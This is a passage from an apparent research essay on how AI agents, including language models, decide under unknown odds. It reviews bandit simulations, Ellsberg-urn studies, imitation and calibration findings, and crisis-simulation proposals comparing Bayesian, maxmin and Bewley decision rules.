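| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull. In a risky world, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. The two cautious agents typically pulled it once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling it until a catastrophe revealed the danger. A catastrophe would occur within 100 pulls in roughly 63% of runs.

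With these numbers, a Bayesian that gives the risky world a probability of α values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10α, which is below 0.3 when α is above 4%. So a Bayesian that gave the risky world even a 5% chance would have avoided that arm once it knew which arm paid better. A defender of precise priors can say that an agent with no evidence should never have started at 1%. A follower of Keynes can answer that nothing in the agent's evidence ruled out 1%, and that the infra-Bayesian agent did not need to choose a figure.

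Caution lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's reward in the mostly safe world. Its regret of 39.6 means that it gave up 0.4 on 99 of its 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent suffered a few catastrophes, each a loss of 1,000, but at a rate of 1.5% these averaged about 15 per run, less than the infra-Bayesian agent lost through caution. Because the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better-paying arm, it never collected the evidence that might have shown the arm to be safe. It would have made the same choice if the risky world had been a one-in-a-million possibility, so its choice depends on which worlds its designers include.

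Aryal and colleagues also tried a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing 1. Their agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. Like the two-gate game, this problem has an opponent that anticipates the agent's choice. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result does not show how it acts when the odds are unknown.

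### How language models choose when odds are missing

Most AI agents in use today are built on language models, which nobody designed to follow Savage, Bewley or the maxmin rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, mostly small open models. Each model could bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or make the same bet on an urn of 50 balls in an unstated ratio. Most chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One version of Olmo3 chose mainly by the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

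Poor arithmetic does not explain the preference for known odds. When the smallest Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, it took gambles with known odds almost exactly when their expected value exceeded the sure payment, yet it still avoided the urn with unknown odds. Reasoning also made models more consistent with four axioms of rational choice, but those axioms concern gambles with known probabilities, so a model can satisfy all of them and still avoid unknown odds.

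The preference was also easy to shift. Prompting that Qwen3 model to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, but inducing sadness by altering its internal activations made it choose the known urn less often. The evidence about the urns had not changed, so the preference did not depend only on how much information the model had.

This experiment cannot show that the models lack a precise prior, because every bet was on red, and a model that thought red was scarce in the unknown urn would have chosen the same way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used Ellsberg's two-urn comparison, which covers both colors. They put 16 questions to 12 models from 2022 to 2024, 100 times each. On the question about ambiguity, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the typical human answer in all 100 responses.

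Even this result has a Bayesian explanation. A Bayesian that gives each color in the unknown urn a probability of one-half is indifferent between the urns, so it loses nothing by choosing the known urn both times. Language models can strongly favor one option even when two are tied. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano took 99.9% of gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2% of those with a lower one. When the two were equal, it took the gamble in only 14% of 571 trials. To test whether a model would accept a smaller prize to avoid unknown odds, researchers could raise the prize for the unknown urn from 30 to 31 and see whether the model still chose the known urn.

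Bini and colleagues found that newer models gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, about 41 percentage points more often than older models. On questions about preferences, newer models gave rational answers about 23 points less often. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on beliefs and worse on preferences. Telling a model to think like an investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only 4.3 points.

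These trends count against the prediction that every departure from the Bayesian standard shrinks as models become more capable, at least for that generation of models. But only one of the six preference questions was about ambiguity. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. If they are right, a different kind of training could reverse the trend.

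### Imitation

Models may also copy human choices from what they have read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in experiments of 400 to 800 separate sessions. In one experiment, they told the models about an invented study in which people either disliked losses more than they liked equal gains or did the reverse. The models shifted toward whichever behavior they had read about, by almost the same amount whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43.

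In another experiment, the models read the abstract of a real paper before deciding which gambles to accept. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 times after one that reported almost none, and about 1.09 times with no abstract. The researchers point out that the model copied loss aversion even though the papers present it as a bias.

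Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test unknown odds. But economists have been writing about Ellsberg's urns since 1961, and a model trained on that literature has processed the typical human answer many times. Near-total ambiguity aversion might reflect what people have written about urns and be weak evidence of how a capable agent would treat a new weapon. Researchers could check this by giving models problems with the same structure but no urns or colored balls.

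### Measuring how closely choices follow expected utility

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a graded measure of how far an agent is from maximizing expected utility. A simple count of human-like answers does not show this distance. In Helzner's model, the chance that an agent picks an option is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility by the agent's own beliefs and values. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the option with the highest EU more reliably.

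Helzner applied this to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's output more random. On the urns, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. With those values, GPT-4o would choose the better of two options that differ by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 utility scale about 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates moved up and down with no clear trend.

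The measure assumes that the agent has a precise prior and rates how reliably the agent acts on that prior. Helzner therefore says it cannot test for ambiguity aversion. He also finds that a few hundred choices reveal little about the agent's beliefs and utilities separately, even when they determine α fairly well. So an observer could show that a model's choices are orderly without learning what probability it gives to any event.

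### Newer models

Studies of more recent models have focused on risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) scores 29 models, including Claude Opus 5, on eight tests of risk preference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses certainty equivalents to measure how nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, choose between safer and riskier bets. Researchers could use the same method to measure how these models value a bet on each color of an unknown urn. That would come much closer to showing whether their choices fit a single prior.

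Other recent work suggests that models settle on an answer too readily. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), five models faced 72 decisions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather whose answers nobody could have known. Given plenty of fabricated evidence, GPT-5.4 committed to an answer every time, Claude Opus 4.8 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 71% of the time. Grok 4.3 committed only 11% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. All five correctly answered all 72 similar questions that did have an answer.

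A Bayesian may reasonably bet on something unknowable if the odds are good enough, so betting is not in itself a mistake. But fabricated evidence should not make an agent more willing to bet. If the same model avoids betting on an urn labeled "unknown" but trusts fabricated weather data, it is probably reacting to how a problem looks rather than to how much evidence it has.

Models also tend to fill gaps in people's preferences. Suppose someone has ranked individual dishes, and a model must say which of two pairs of dishes the person would prefer. Sometimes the ranking does not determine the answer, as when one pair contains both the person's favorite and least favorite dish. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never point this out, though they are much better at detecting when a dish was never ranked. Such models seem unlikely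 to follow Bewley's rule by default, since it requires an agent to recognize when it has no preference.

### Crisis simulations

A simulated crisis is closer to the holder's situation than an urn is. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a model scored its support for invasion 100 times for each version of a scenario. When the stated probability of victory was high, its scores were higher on average and varied more between runs. The scenarios varied the probability of victory, but not how well that probability was known.

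*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. Before each move, a model predicts what its opponent will do, rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and assesses the risk that it has misread the situation. Researchers can compare these statements with the opponent's next move. To distinguish the views, they would also have to vary the amount of evidence the model has while keeping the average probability the same.

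The holder's decision would make a suitable scenario. In one version, the capability has succeeded in 400 of 1,000 realistic trials. In another, it has never been tried, and advisers agree only that its chance of success is between 20% and 60%. The rival offers 25 units in both. An agent that settles on 40% in both versions should fight in both, since fighting is then worth 30 units. A maxmin agent should fight in the first version but accept the offer in the second, where fighting is worth only 10 units at the lowest probability, 20%. The researchers would also need a decision in which the agent gains if the capability fails, to distinguish a maxmin agent from one that has settled on a low probability.

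Experiments should also vary the agent's doubt about its own attack separately from its doubt about the rival's intentions. The two doubts push a maxmin agent considering a first strike in opposite directions, so changing both at once could hide a strong effect.

### What greater capability can change

More capable models make fewer calculation errors. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-4o mini took 83% of the favorable gambles and 54% of the unfavorable ones when the odds were known, while GPT-5.2 took 99% and 3%. Inconsistencies that come from poor arithmetic should therefore disappear as models improve.

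A capable agent can also use evidence that a weaker one would overlook. Suppose it reads every engineer's report on the capability and narrows the range for its chance of success from between 20% and 60% to between 35% and 50%. The value of fighting then narrows from between 10 and 50 units to between 25 and 40. For any offer below 25 or above 40, Bayesian, maxmin and Bewley agents with these beliefs will all make the same choice. A maxmin agent could therefore appear less ambiguity averse even though it still follows the same rule.

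A more capable agent should also overlook fewer possibilities, because it knows more history and engineering and can think of more side effects. This helps most with things that do not react to the agent, such as the physics of a weapon. A rival that grows more capable at the same pace will still be too complex for the agent to model fully.

However, more reasoning does not always help. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) varied how long seven models reasoned about questions he calls Knightian, such as forecasts of one-off events and strategic choices. Across 7,875 responses, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points, but not on comparison questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in capable medium-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Some of the Knightian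 questions were ethical dilemmas, for which accuracy depends on the scorer's standard. Bogdan attributes the effect to the models lacking information about how reliable their evidence is. A Bayesian could represent that uncertainty with a wide prior.

Equally capable models may still differ in their attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on standard benchmarks differ systematically in how much risk they take, and that the differences persist across three tasks. If attitudes to ambiguity vary in the same way, two equally capable agents could be given the same probability range of 20% to 60% and make different choices.

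Some uncertainty about opponents comes from limits in the data rather than in the agent. Clifton's proposer could not identify the responder's motive, however many games it observed. A more capable proposer might devise an experiment to reveal the motive, but a more capable responder would anticipate it. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models followed the 2026 conflict in the Middle East using only the information available at each point. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many actors. Hidden motives could explain that difference, though useful data may instead be scarcer for political questions.

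Greater capability also doesn't necessarily give separately built agents the same prior, as Torges argued. In Clifton's example, the threatener that misjudged its target and the target itself could both be perfect Bayesians. They would value bets consistently, accept free information and choose the same option from any starting point, so they would pass every test in the first table. To detect this danger, developers have to test the agents together or, before they meet, compare the probabilities each assigns to the other's behavior.
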